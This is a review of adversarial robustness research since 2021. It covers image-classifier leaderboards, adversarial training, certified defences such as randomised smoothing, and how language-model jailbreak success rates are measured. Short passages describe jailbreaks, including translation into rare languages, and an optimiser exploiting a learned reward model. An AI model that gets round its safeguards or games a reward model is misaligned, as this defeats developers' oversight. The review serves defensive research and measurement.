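# Adversarial robustness since 2021: image classifiers, certificates and language-model jailbreaks

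## What the 2021 list asked for and how robustness is measured

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct outputs when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Researchers call an input altered this way an adversarial example. Work on the subject goes back to the early 2000s and grew quickly after 2013, when experiments showed that changes too small for a person to notice can make a neural network mislabel an image. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, put the literature at more than 3,000 papers. Much of it concerns image classifiers. Newer work studies language models, where the attacker wants an answer that the developer trained the model to refuse.

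In September 2021, four researchers included adversarial robustness in a list of unsolved safety problems and suggested how the field should address it. The list is a good baseline for judging the work done since, because it is specific and includes a forecast.

### The list

Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt of UC Berkeley, Nicholas Carlini of Google and John Schulman of OpenAI published *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* in 2021. The paper divides the field into four areas. Robustness means withstanding hazards, monitoring means spotting them, and alignment means building models that pursue the goals people actually have. Systemic safety deals with the surroundings a model works in, for instance by using machine learning to defend computer networks. The paper further divides robustness into withstanding rare, extreme events that nobody planned for and withstanding adversaries.

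The half on adversaries takes up less than a page. Its motivation is that companies use neural networks to detect intruders and malware, and an attacker who can fool these networks can evade detection. Hendrycks and colleagues judged that defences were struggling to keep pace with attacks.

The 2021 list mainly criticized the choice of attacks that researchers studied. Most of the field worked on ℓp robustness, in which the attacker may change an input only by a small amount, measured by a mathematical norm. The list granted that simplified problems drive progress, but advised researchers to "avoid focusing too heavily on any one particular simplification". For example, a malware author only needs to evade the detector, and can do so without making the program look almost identical to a harmless one. Someone uploading a pirated picture can rotate it, or distort it in a way the copyright filter's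 designers never thought of. The list therefore asked for work on attacks that a person could plainly see, and on attacks whose form the defender does not know beforehand.

Hendrycks and colleagues also wanted research on weaker attackers. Many effective attacks assume full access to the network, but real attackers can often only send inputs and look at outputs. The researchers thought a practical defence against these attackers might be possible if the developer never released the model and the attacker could make few or no queries.

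The 2021 list included two assumptions about defenders that researchers had hardly explored. The first is that a system can have several sensors, as real systems often do. A self-driving car, for example, could compare its cameras and catch an image that fools only one of them. The second is that a defence can change while in use, whereas most published defences stay fixed after training.

The rest of the list was closer to what the field was already doing. It included better training data (simulated, augmented or repurposed from elsewhere), more robust architectures, better loss functions and better adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked versions of its training inputs. It also included certificates, which are mathematical guarantees that no attack of a stated kind can change an answer. The list ended with the hope that robustness to adversaries and robustness to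 highly unusual events might be one problem, and the suggestion that models could flag adversarial inputs as anomalies or give them low confidence.

None of these examples involves a chatbot, and whether the list covers jailbreaks is a separate question. But the adversary could also be an AI system. The paper's discussion of alignment describes a neural network that learns to score how good an outcome is, and a second AI system that tries to get a high score. The second system has an incentive to find inputs that the first one scores wrongly, which is very close to searching for adversarial examples. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that learned reward functions need adversarial robustness too.

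An appendix rates every problem from one to three dots for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Adversarial robustness got two dots for importance and one for neglectedness, the rating for topics among the ten most researched at leading conferences. The appendix does, however, describe robustness to unforeseen adversaries as fairly neglected. Adversarial robustness also got two dots for tractability, a rating defined by a forecast: "We expect to reliably and continually make progress on the problem."

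In 2022 Hendrycks and a co-author covered the same topics on the Effective Altruism Forum for readers worried about human extinction. They raised the importance rating to three dots, left the other two ratings unchanged, and described the research as "(slowly) progressing". They also judged that general advances in AI barely help adversarial robustness, in effect predicting that scale would barely help. They favored studying images first because attacks on images are very strong, since an attacker can follow an image classifier's gradient (the direction in which small changes to the input raise its error most). Attacks on text were weaker at the time. They also listed an objection to starting with images, which was that little knowledge seemed to pass from image robustness to text robustness.

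### One small image

Most robustness measurements use one of two image collections, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour pictures in ten classes such as frog, ship and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Each picture is only 32 by 32 pixels. ImageNet is far larger. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a yearly contest, running since 2010, with hundreds of object categories and millions of images. Classifiers usually compete on a version with 1,000 classes and photographs of ordinary size.

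A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, so it is stored as 3,072 whole numbers from 0 to 255. The standard attack limit is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which measures only the largest single change. The attacker may raise or lower each value by at most 8, so a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. A change of 8 is about 3% of the range, but the attacker can change all 3,072 values at once.

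That freedom makes the problem hard. With 17 choices per value, a single picture has up to 17^3072 altered versions, a number with about 3,780 digits, so nobody can check them all. An attacker with full access to the classifier instead uses the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each value makes the correct label less likely. The attack moves all the values a little in the direction that does, pulls back any that have left the permitted range, and repeats. If the classifier labeled the original picture a horse and labels the result a deer, the attack has found an adversarial example.

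Adversarial training turns the same search into a lesson. In symbols, the trainer looks for model parameters θ that achieve

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

where x is a picture, y its correct label, f_θ the classifier, L the size of its error and δ any change within the limit. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the trainer's.

Some limits instead use the ℓ2 norm, which measures the Euclidean length of the whole change. The usual ℓ2 limit for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, with colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This lets an attacker change every value by about 2.3 steps, or a single value by about 127. For ImageNet the usual ℓ∞ limit is 4/255, half the ℓ∞ limit for CIFAR-10. Croce and colleagues took these limits from earlier literature, which had set them so that no permitted change should alter the true label. For CIFAR-10 that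 assumption fails more often than one might expect, which affects estimates of how much room for improvement is left.

### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

A robustness figure can be interpreted only with a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argued in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without one, a defence is either impossible or trivial to refute. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks by much the same criteria in its taxonomy. In the CIFAR-10 case above, the attacker wants any wrong label, may change each value by up to 8 steps, and knows everything about the classifier. The assumption of full knowledge follows an old rule of cryptography, that a defence should hold even when the enemy knows how it works.

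Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. True robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every permitted change. The goal is to measure true robust accuracy, but Croce and colleagues note that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for a single-layer network. This makes exact computation impractical for networks of useful size, so researchers estimate upper and lower bounds instead.

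Researchers use attacks and proofs to bound the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every permitted change. The published "robust accuracy" is the share still labelled correctly after a particular attack. This is an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed on more images. Certified accuracy is the share that are labelled correctly and have a proof that no permitted change alters the label. It is a lower bound, since an image without a proof may still be safe.

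Suppose a hypothetical classifier labels 94 of 100 clean images correctly. An attack breaks 24 of those, leaving 70, and a proof covers 50 of the 70. True robust accuracy is then between 50% and 70%, because the other 20 images have been neither broken nor proved safe. A better attack lowers the upper bound and a better proof raises the lower bound, even if the classifier stays the same.

Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack give lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy only when both are measured on the same classifier with the same limit on perturbation size. The highest reported values of the two usually come from different models, so the gap between them doesn't measure the uncertainty about either model's robustness.

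The reliability of the upper figure depends on the attack used to measure it. Some defences hide their gradients, by accident or design, so gradient attacks fail even though adversarial examples are as plentiful as before. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence being tested. They thought evaluations without one had very little value. Designing an adaptive attack for every new defence takes skilled labour, so the RobustBench leaderboard of Croce and colleagues uses AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks. Three of them follow gradients, and the fourth only queries the model. Croce and colleagues also invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, and publish the lower accuracy when one succeeds.

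To keep its fixed test reliable, the leaderboard at launch excluded classifiers that behave randomly or run their own optimisation on each input. This ruled out some defences that adapt in use, although the 2021 list included a request for more of them. The exclusion is defensible because such defences had often looked strong and then been broken, but it means the cleanest record of progress covers only part of the list.

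Carlini and colleagues point out that a certificate covers only the specific images tested and gives no guarantee about the next one. Some certificates are also statistical. The guarantee from randomised smoothing, the method in Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), holds with high probability. Users of the method must also choose how much random noise to add, because more noise certifies larger changes but lowers accuracy on small ones.

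### Attack success rates

Robustness in language models is measured with jailbreaks, inputs that make a model give help its developer trained or configured it to refuse. The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of forbidden requests, on which an attack gets the unwanted output. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) note that a common version counts a request as broken if any one of several responses succeeds. They calculate that an attack with a 1% chance per independent try has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries. The rate also depends on the judge, the person or program that decides what counts as success. When Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate a request into a rarely used language, the success rate was 96.0% according to a judge that only looked for refusal phrases, and 2.7% according to a language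 model that graded whether the answers were specific and convincing. Many of the supposed successes on one model were responses that only translated the request back into English.

### What counts as a stall

Robustness has stalled when the best result under a fixed threat model improves little from year to year and remains far below clean accuracy or human performance. A gain of half a point a year is a stall if the remaining gap is 25 points, but not if it is one point.

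The yearly gain is the easier half to measure if the limit ε and the test images stay the same. Even then, the best reported score can drop when someone finds a stronger attack, or rise because a team used more training data.

How far robust accuracy still has to rise depends on the target. In early 2021 the best CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench had 66.56% robust and 92.23% clean accuracy, a gap of about 26 points. But a model's own clean accuracy is a poor target, because a classifier that labelled every image a frog would score 10% on both and have no gap. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) instead compared 186 robust models with undefended ones. The best clean accuracy among undefended classifiers is 99.50% on CIFAR-10 and 91.00% on ImageNet. By that standard, the 2021 entry was about 33 points short.

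Even 99.50% may be too high a target. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people the attacked CIFAR-10 images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that human accuracy under this attack is around 90%. On roughly one attacked image in ten, the permitted change had altered the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. The study was small, so 90% is a rough figure, but it still seems a fairer target for CIFAR-10. The 2021 entry falls about 23 points short of it. Where nobody has measured human accuracy, the accuracy of the best undefended classifier has to serve as the target.

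This test measures robustness in the simplified setting that the 2021 list warned about. As Carlini and colleagues point out, robustness to small ℓp changes does not imply robustness to realistic attackers, but a model that lacks the first almost certainly lacks the second. Stalled progress at 8/255 is therefore evidence that the wider problem remains unsolved, but a gain at 8/255 may not mean any progress on it.

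The test is much harder to run for jailbreaks. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two attack success rates can be compared only if both are valid measurements of comparable quantities, with matching threat models and standards of success. They found that published comparisons often don't meet these conditions. Success rates from 2023 and 2026 usually differ in the attack, the requests, the number of tries and the judge, so a falling rate could mean safer models or just a stricter judge.

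## Image-classifier leaderboards from 2021 to 2026

Image classifiers are much easier to compare from year to year than language models, because the RobustBench leaderboard has scored them since 2020 with the same test images, perturbation limits and attacks. The top entries all use adversarial training, so the leaderboard is mostly a record of what researchers have added to that method. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) attribute the method's hold on the top places partly to the leaderboard's rules, which exclude several rival methods. They add that certified defences often do worse under attack or run slowly.

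### Adversarial training

Adversarial training minimises a classifier's average error on the worst permitted version of each training picture, which trainers approximate with projected gradient descent (PGD). One step of PGD is

x_next = Π( x_now + α · sign(∇L(f_θ(x_now), y)) )

The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient ∇L for each colour value, so every value moves by the same amount α. The projection Π moves any value outside the permitted range back to the nearest edge of that range.

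Huang and colleagues use common settings for CIFAR-10: a step of 2/255, ten steps and a limit of 8/255. A colour value that starts at 120 and always moves up reaches its limit of 128 in four steps and stays there. The remaining steps let a value that first moved the wrong way cross to the opposite limit. After the attack, the trainer adjusts the classifier's parameters to do better on the altered picture. Each adjustment takes ten gradient computations for the attack and one for the learning, so adversarial training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

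Most recent record attempts replace the plain objective with the TRADES loss, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019. In its usual form the trainer looks for

min over θ of the average of [ L(f_θ(x), y) + β · max over δ of KL( f_θ(x) ‖ f_θ(x + δ) ) ]

The first term is the error on the unaltered picture. The second compares the classifier's outputs on the unaltered and altered pictures using the KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. It penalises the classifier only for changing its output, regardless of the correct label. The number β sets the balance between the two terms, and a large β usually raises robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy.

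Adversarial training also has a persistent weakness called robust overfitting, in which robustness on test pictures starts to fall partway through training even though the error on training pictures is still going down. Even leading models do far better on pictures they have trained on. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) ran a strong gradient attack on one of the top CIFAR-10 classifiers, which still labelled 94.69% of the attacked training pictures correctly but only 73.45% of the attacked test pictures. Most of the remaining difficulty for this classifier was therefore in generalising to new pictures.

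### How the leaderboard scores a model

A badly chosen step size can make PGD miss a classifier's weakness, so the classifier looks robust. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein designed AutoAttack in 2020 so that evaluators would not have to choose the step size. Two of its four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One increases the ordinary training error, and the other shrinks the margin between the correct label and a chosen wrong one. The third attack searches for the smallest change that flips the label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes to square patches and keeps those that help, without using gradients. A picture counts towards robust accuracy only if the classifier labels it correctly and all four attacks fail.

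Croce and colleagues barred classifiers that behave randomly or optimise on each input. They also required entries to have gradients that are generally not zero, since three of the four attacks need them. Together these rules exclude diffusion purification, among other methods. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures. Purification adds noise to an incoming picture, then uses a diffusion model to remove it, in the hope of removing the attack as well.

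The rules probably haven't kept much real progress off the leaderboards. Huang and colleagues note that purification has proved vulnerable to adaptive attacks. They also re-tested a classifier built on the internal features of a diffusion model, and its robust accuracy dropped substantially once the attack accounted for the classifier's randomness. A more promising excluded approach adds noise to a picture, has a diffusion model reconstruct it once for each possible class, and picks the class with the best reconstruction. Huang and colleagues list adversarial robustness among this approach's strengths, but the computation it requires grows with the number of classes, which makes a full test on ImageNet impractical.

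### The CIFAR-10 record

The best entry in early 2021 had 66.56% robust accuracy at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. The record was still 66.6% at the end of June 2022 (Jacob Steinhardt, *AI forecasting one year in*, 2022).

The largest single gain came in 2023, when Zekai Wang and colleagues reached 70.69% by training on synthetic images. They generated 50 million images, a thousand times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, using a diffusion model trained without extra real photographs. Results that Huang and colleagues collected suggest that the number of synthetic images matters. With one million, a mid-sized network reached 63.35%. Doubling the length of training raised this only to 63.96%, while 20 million images and a longer run raised it to 67.31%. Wang and colleagues also used a larger network for their record, so not all of their gain came from the data.

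Training on synthetic pictures most likely helps by reducing overfitting, because a classifier can't easily memorise 50 million of them, even though the generator has seen nothing that the classifier could not have seen. Most researchers have credited the improvement to better image quality, but Huang and colleagues doubt that quality is the essential factor. They point to earlier evidence that the synthetic pictures are easier to classify than real ones.

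In 2023, ShengYun Peng and colleagues gained 0.38 points by redesigning the network. Bartoldson and colleagues gained another 2.64 points in 2024 with a larger network, after fitting scaling laws to plan the training. Amini and colleagues then gained 1.57 points by adding MeanSparse, a modification to the trained network.

| Year | Work | Main change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gain in points |
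|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Best entry of early 2021 | Starting point | 92.23% | 66.56% | – |
| 2023 | Wang and colleagues | 50 million synthetic pictures | 93.25% | 70.69% | 4.13 |
| 2023 | Peng and colleagues | Network design | 93.27% | 71.07% | 0.38 |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | Larger network, planned with scaling laws | 93.68% | 73.71% | 2.64 |
| 2024 | Amini and colleagues | MeanSparse | 93.63% | 75.28% | 1.57 |

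The record rose by 8.72 points from 2021 to 2024, or about 2.9 points a year. It did not change until at least mid-2022, then rose by about 4.5 points in 2023 and 4.2 in 2024. Human accuracy is roughly 90%, so the gap between the record and human performance shrank from about 23 points to about 15, a reduction of a bit more than a third in three years.

These gains carry over only partly to a different kind of attack. Wang and colleagues trained the same network design separately for each of the two usual attack limits. Under an ℓ2 attack of size 0.5, the version trained against ℓ2 changes of that size kept 84.97% accuracy, while the version trained against ℓ∞ changes kept only 69.78%. Peng and colleagues' redesigned network, which had improved the ℓ∞ record, kept 68.71%. Both kinds of attack make small changes to colour values, so the 15-point gap between Wang's two versions is a bad sign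 for robustness to the unforeseen attacks that were a concern in the 2021 list.

### MeanSparse and its hidden gradients

MeanSparse needs no retraining, which makes it unusual among the record holders. Amini and colleagues took finished, adversarially trained classifiers and inserted a small operation before each activation function, the simple nonlinear step between a network's layers. Each layer's output consists of channels, which respond to different features of the picture. Amini and colleagues ran the training pictures through the network once and recorded the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every channel. The inserted operation is

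output = μ if |input − μ| ≤ α·σ, and output = input otherwise

If a channel has a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.50, and α is 0.2, every value from 0.30 to 0.50 becomes 0.40 and all other values stay the same. The reasoning is that values near the mean are the most common and so carry the least information about the picture, but an attacker can still exploit small shifts among them.

In one ImageNet network, an α of 0.25 raised accuracy under a gradient attack from 52.24% to 53.92% and lowered clean accuracy by less than a percentage point. But an α of 0.5 cut clean accuracy from 73.58% to 61.78% and also reduced robustness.

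The gain is suspect because the operation is flat near the mean. Its gradient there is zero, so gradient-based attacks lose some of the information they use. Amini and colleagues acknowledged this masking and tested whether it explained the improvement, using ResNet-18, a small network, on CIFAR-10.

The first test of MeanSparse used Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. With α at 0.2, MeanSparse raised accuracy under this attack from 57.37% to 60.30%, so gradient masking can't fully explain the gain. The second test used an adaptive attack that penalises changes MeanSparse would erase. MeanSparse raised accuracy by 2.00 points under this attack, compared with 2.33 points (from 51.56% to 53.89%) under an ordinary 50-step PGD attack.

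Another experiment is mildly reassuring. Adding MeanSparse to a network without adversarial training left its accuracy at essentially zero under the usual 8/255 attack. If MeanSparse only kept the attack from finding adversarial examples that still existed, it would probably have made that network look robust too.

So most of the gain is probably real, but Amini and colleagues ran the adaptive attack on ResNet-18, not on the much larger record holder. If the record holder lost the same share of its improvement, its gain would fall from 1.57 points to about 1.35, though the share could differ. A stricter test would attack the record holder itself and use a smooth approximation of the flat operation when computing gradients. For now, 75.28% seems plausible but less certain than 73.71%.

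### After 2024

Bunzel checked the leaderboard's rankings for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes) and ImageNet in July 2026 and found no model more recent than 2024. MeanSparse was still first in all three.

In 2025 Wu and colleagues applied Wang's training recipe to ViT-B/2, a vision transformer that processes an image as patches of 2 by 2 pixels, and reached 71.31% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Huang and colleagues raised this to 72.03% in February 2026, about three points below the 2024 record. Their figure is comparable with the leaderboard's because they used AutoAttack and the usual perturbation limit.

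Huang and colleagues' idea was to use the diffusion model for more than making pictures. While the classifier trains on an attacked picture, an extra term in the loss rewards it for having internal features similar to those that a frozen diffusion model computes for the unattacked original with a little noise added. The trainer minimises

L_AT − λ · similarity(classifier features, diffusion features)

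where L_AT is the ordinary adversarial training loss and λ, set to 1.2, is the weight on similarity. After training, the diffusion model is no longer needed, so the classifier runs as fast as before. Noisy inputs alone don't explain the benefit. When Huang and colleagues swapped the diffusion model for a network trained to classify noisy pictures, robust accuracy fell from 64.09% to 62.62%, which is below the 63.35% they started from.

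The method helps most where data is scarce. It added 2.44 points for a network trained without synthetic pictures, 0.74 with one million of them, 0.55 with 20 million, and 0.72 for the ViT-B/2 trained on 50 million. The networks differ, so these gains aren't directly comparable, but the diffusion features seem to partly duplicate what the synthetic pictures provide.

A leaderboard without new entries is weak evidence that research has stalled. Researchers may have stopped submitting, or may be unwilling to pay for training runs on the scale of the 2024 record. Huang and colleagues were testing whether one component helps, which doesn't require the largest possible network. They also didn't combine it with MeanSparse, which works on transformers too, so somebody could probably beat 72.03% with existing methods.

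Still, the gains in these later experiments are smaller than those of 2023 and 2024, and they start from a lower base. The 2021 list's forecast of steady progress fits 2023 and 2024 well, but it fits the period before mid-2022 and the leaderboard since 2024 poorly. After 2024, CIFAR-10 research seems to have slowed and the leaderboard seems to have stalled.

Clean accuracy did improve in 2026. Huang and colleagues' best classifier reaches 95.13%, 1.5 points more than the record holder. Someone who mostly classifies ordinary images might reasonably prefer it.

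### ImageNet

ImageNet classifiers remain further from their target than CIFAR-10 classifiers, even though the usual perturbation limit, 4/255, is half as large. The leading model before MeanSparse was a Swin-L, a large vision transformer that Chang Liu and colleagues had trained adversarially, with 59.56% robust accuracy. Amini and colleagues used MeanSparse to raise this to 62.12%, while clean accuracy barely changed, from 78.92% to 78.86%. The gain of 2.56 points is larger than the one on CIFAR-10 but less certain, because Amini and colleagues ran their adaptive attack only on a CIFAR-10 network.

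Synthetic pictures also help on ImageNet. Huang and colleagues took networks already trained on a large image collection and trained them adversarially on ImageNet. A ConvNeXt-B, a mid-sized convolutional network, reached 49.40%, rising to 54.34% with four million synthetic pictures and to 56.42% when the diffusion features were added as well. With the same additions, a vision transformer of similar size went from 51.62% to 54.88% and then to 55.53%. These are large improvements for networks with the same pretraining, but the results are still about six points below the leaderboard's best.

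The best robust accuracy on the ImageNet leaderboard is 62.12%, about 29 points below the 91.00% clean accuracy of the best undefended classifier. Part of that gap comes from errors on unaltered images, of which the robust model labels only 79% correctly. Much larger training runs outside the leaderboard have exceeded 62.12%.

### The price in clean accuracy

Papers on robust classifiers usually report clean accuracy without the figure for an ordinary classifier, so readers can't tell how much accuracy was lost in gaining robustness. Bunzel calculated the difference for all 186 models in four RobustBench rankings. The table gives the average shortfall in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

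| Ranking | Models | Against the best undefended classifier | Against a similar undefended network | Ten most robust models, against the best undefended classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 12.01 | 7.59 | 5.85 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 7.71 | 3.50 | 5.70 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 29.47 | 17.47 | 21.21 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 17.88 | 8.52 | 13.06 |

Some of Bunzel's figure captions give different numbers, but they can't be right. One puts every CIFAR-10 model below 64% clean accuracy, when the average in the tables is 87.49%.

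Comparing adversarially trained models with the best undefended classifier overstates the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because that classifier often has a better design and sometimes far more training data. Comparing them with similar undefended networks is fairer but inexact, because for about half the models Bunzel could find no published accuracy for an undefended network of the same design and used a related design instead. With exact matches only, the average shortfall is 7.92 points for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, 4.04 for CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, 13.96 for CIFAR-100 and still 8.52 for ImageNet.

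The CIFAR-10 record holder for robust accuracy mislabels about 6.4% of unaltered images, roughly thirteen times the 0.5% error rate of the best undefended classifier. A company that is rarely attacked would have trouble justifying the extra errors.

Robust models have lost less clean accuracy over time. The average clean accuracy of new CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ ranking rose from 84.56% in 2020 to 91.42% in 2024, and the ImageNet average rose from 60.25% to 77.35% over the same years. The smallest shortfall in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ is 4.27 points, achieved by MixedNUTS, a 2024 system that combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one.

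Progress looks much smaller on CIFAR-100, which has the same image size and perturbation limit as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes. The best model, which again uses MeanSparse, has a robust accuracy of 44.78%. Its clean accuracy is about 75%, about 21 points below that of the best undefended classifier.

### The 2021 forecasts

A month before the list of unsolved problems appeared, Steinhardt's research group opened a public forecasting contest on the platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best CIFAR-10 robust accuracy as of June 30 in each year from 2022 to 2025, along with the best results on competition mathematics (MATH), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) and video recognition. Between 60 and 70 people took part, with $5,000 in prizes for each of the four benchmarks.

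The crowd predicted 70.4% robust accuracy for June 2022, and the outcome was 66.6%. Robustness was the only one of the four benchmarks to fall short of its forecast. The best MATH score was 50.3%, against a forecast of 12.7%, and the best MMLU score was 67.5%, against 57.1%. Video recognition came in slightly above its forecast. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because it suggested that AI capabilities were advancing quickly while safety properties lagged.

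The crowd's robustness forecast missed by a small margin. Steinhardt noted that the outcome was towards the edge of the crowd's probability distribution, but still in a region the crowd had given reasonable probability. The contest's first year also happened to fall in a period when the record did not improve. Wang and colleagues passed 70.4% in 2023, so the crowd was too early by perhaps a year.

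Steinhardt's next review, *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), scored only the predictions for MATH and MMLU, so it doesn't show whether the later robustness forecasts did better. The crowd's first forecast implied gains of about 3.8 points a year. At that pace from 2021, the record would have been near 78% in mid-2024 and near 86% in mid-2026. The best result of 2024 was 75.28%, about 3 points below the implied figure, and by mid-2026 the leaderboard's record was more than 10 points below it.

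## Proofs from random noise on ImageNet

The leaderboard's figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, and lower bounds require proofs. The most widely used method of proof on ImageNet is randomised smoothing, in the form Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave it in 2019. Sun, Mao and Vechev note in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) that deterministic certificates, which need no sampling, scale poorly to large networks.

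### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier from an existing one, called the base classifier. The new classifier makes thousands of copies of a picture, adds fresh Gaussian noise to every colour value in each copy, runs the base classifier on all of them, and outputs the most common label. With colour values from 0 to 1, researchers usually set the noise's standard deviation σ to 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Even 0.25 is about 64 steps on the 0-to-255 colour scale, so the copies look heavily speckled.

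Let p be the probability that the base classifier gives the winning label on a random noisy copy. If p is above one half, no change to the picture with an ℓ2 length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the outcome of the vote. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve: 0.5 becomes 0, 0.841 becomes 1 and 0.977 becomes 2. With σ = 0.25, a radius of 0.5 therefore needs a p of about 0.977.

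The formula works because an attacker who shifts the picture also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how much the base classifier's answers can differ between them. The worst base classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, with the right label on one side and a wrong label on the other. If it labels 97.7% of the copies correctly, the boundary lies two standard deviations from the picture. A shift of 0.25 (one standard deviation) cuts that share to 84.1%, and a shift of 0.5 cuts it to 50%, where the majority can flip. Any other base classifier with the same p labels at least as many of the shifted copies correctly.

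The proof depends on the base classifier only through p. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls this the "black-box" property, and it is why the method works with any classifier.

The noise is also far larger than the attacks it protects against. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 150,528 colour values, so noise with σ = 0.25 has a length of about 97, almost 200 times the radius of 0.5. But the noise is spread over all directions, and its typical size along the attacker's direction is only 0.25.

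Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so researchers count votes and calculate a lower bound that holds with 99.9% confidence. If 9,900 of 10,000 copies get the winning label, the bound is about 0.9865 and the radius at σ = 0.25 is about 0.55. If all 10,000 copies get the same label, the bound is about 0.9993, which caps the radius near 0.8. Using 100,000 copies would raise the cap only to about 0.95.

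Certifying larger radii therefore takes more noise. With 10,000 noisy copies, the largest certifiable radius is about 1.6 at σ = 0.5 and 3.2 at σ = 1, but the base classifier has to recognise much noisier pictures at the higher setting. Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy pictures and certified 49% of ImageNet test images at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3. Their classifier for radius 0.5 labelled only 67% of unaltered pictures correctly.

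### Diffusion denoised smoothing

An alternative is to remove the noise from the image and then use an ordinary classifier. Salman and colleagues did this in 2020 with denoisers they trained themselves, and reached a certified accuracy of 33% at radius 0.5. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) replaced the denoiser with a diffusion model that another team had already trained to generate images.

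The only technical obstacle was to match the two kinds of noise. A diffusion model learns from pictures of the form

x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · noise

where α_t falls from near 1 towards 0 as the timestep t increases. Smoothing adds noise without shrinking the picture. Dividing x_t by √α_t gives the original picture plus noise of variance (1 − α_t)/α_t, so the right timestep is the one where

σ² = (1 − α_t) / α_t

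Diffusion models use colour values from −1 to 1, which doubles a σ of 0.25 to 0.5, so the defence uses the timestep where α_t is 0.8. It multiplies each noisy copy by √0.8, runs the diffusion model once at that timestep, and passes the cleaned picture to the classifier.

Image generators normally run the diffusion model many times, removing a little noise at each step. Carlini and colleagues found that a single run took less computation and was more accurate for this purpose. The usual process adds fresh noise at every step, and the diffusion model then fills in realistic details that were not in the original. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) also reports that extra steps add variance and lower clean accuracy. The added noise seems to cause the loss of accuracy, because a multi-step method without it did better than a single run in Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests. At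 σ = 1, the multi-step method raised one classifier's accuracy on denoised pictures from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it needed 35 runs of the diffusion model per picture.

For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues combined a 552-million-parameter diffusion model with BEiT-large, a 305-million-parameter vision transformer with 88.6% clean accuracy. They certified 71.1% of 1,000 test images at radius 0.5, 54.3% at radius 1 and 13.1% at radius 3. The previous best at radius 0.5 was 57.0%.

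Older methods still did better at large radii. In Carlini and colleagues' table, DRT, an ensemble method from 2021, is slightly ahead of their method at radius 1.5 (39.8% against 38.1%) and radius 2 (30.4% against 29.5%), although they describe their method as ahead up to radius 2. At radius 3, DRT leads by ten points, with 23.4%.

Carlini and colleagues suspect that the diffusion model sometimes "hallucinates" features of the wrong class when given very noisy images. Even rare mistakes can prevent certification at a large radius. To certify radius 3 with σ = 1 and 10,000 noisy copies, the base classifier can mislabel at most three of them.

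The headline figures also come from different classifiers. The 71.1% at radius 0.5 is for the classifier with σ = 0.25, which can't certify anything at radius 1. The classifier with σ = 1 certifies 13.1% at radius 3, but only 50.0% at radius 0.5. Jeong and Shin (2023) point out in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* that taking the best σ for each radius assumes knowing in advance how much noise suits each image, so no single classifier achieves the published curve.

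### How much came from better image models

Most of the improvement at radius 0.5 came from the classifier. *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) repeated the 2022 method with ResNet-50, the older network used for many earlier results. It certified 49.0% of images at radius 0.5, compared with 57.0% for the best older methods. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) used a vision transformer with 81.35% clean accuracy and got 61.0%. The figure with BEiT-large is 71.1%.

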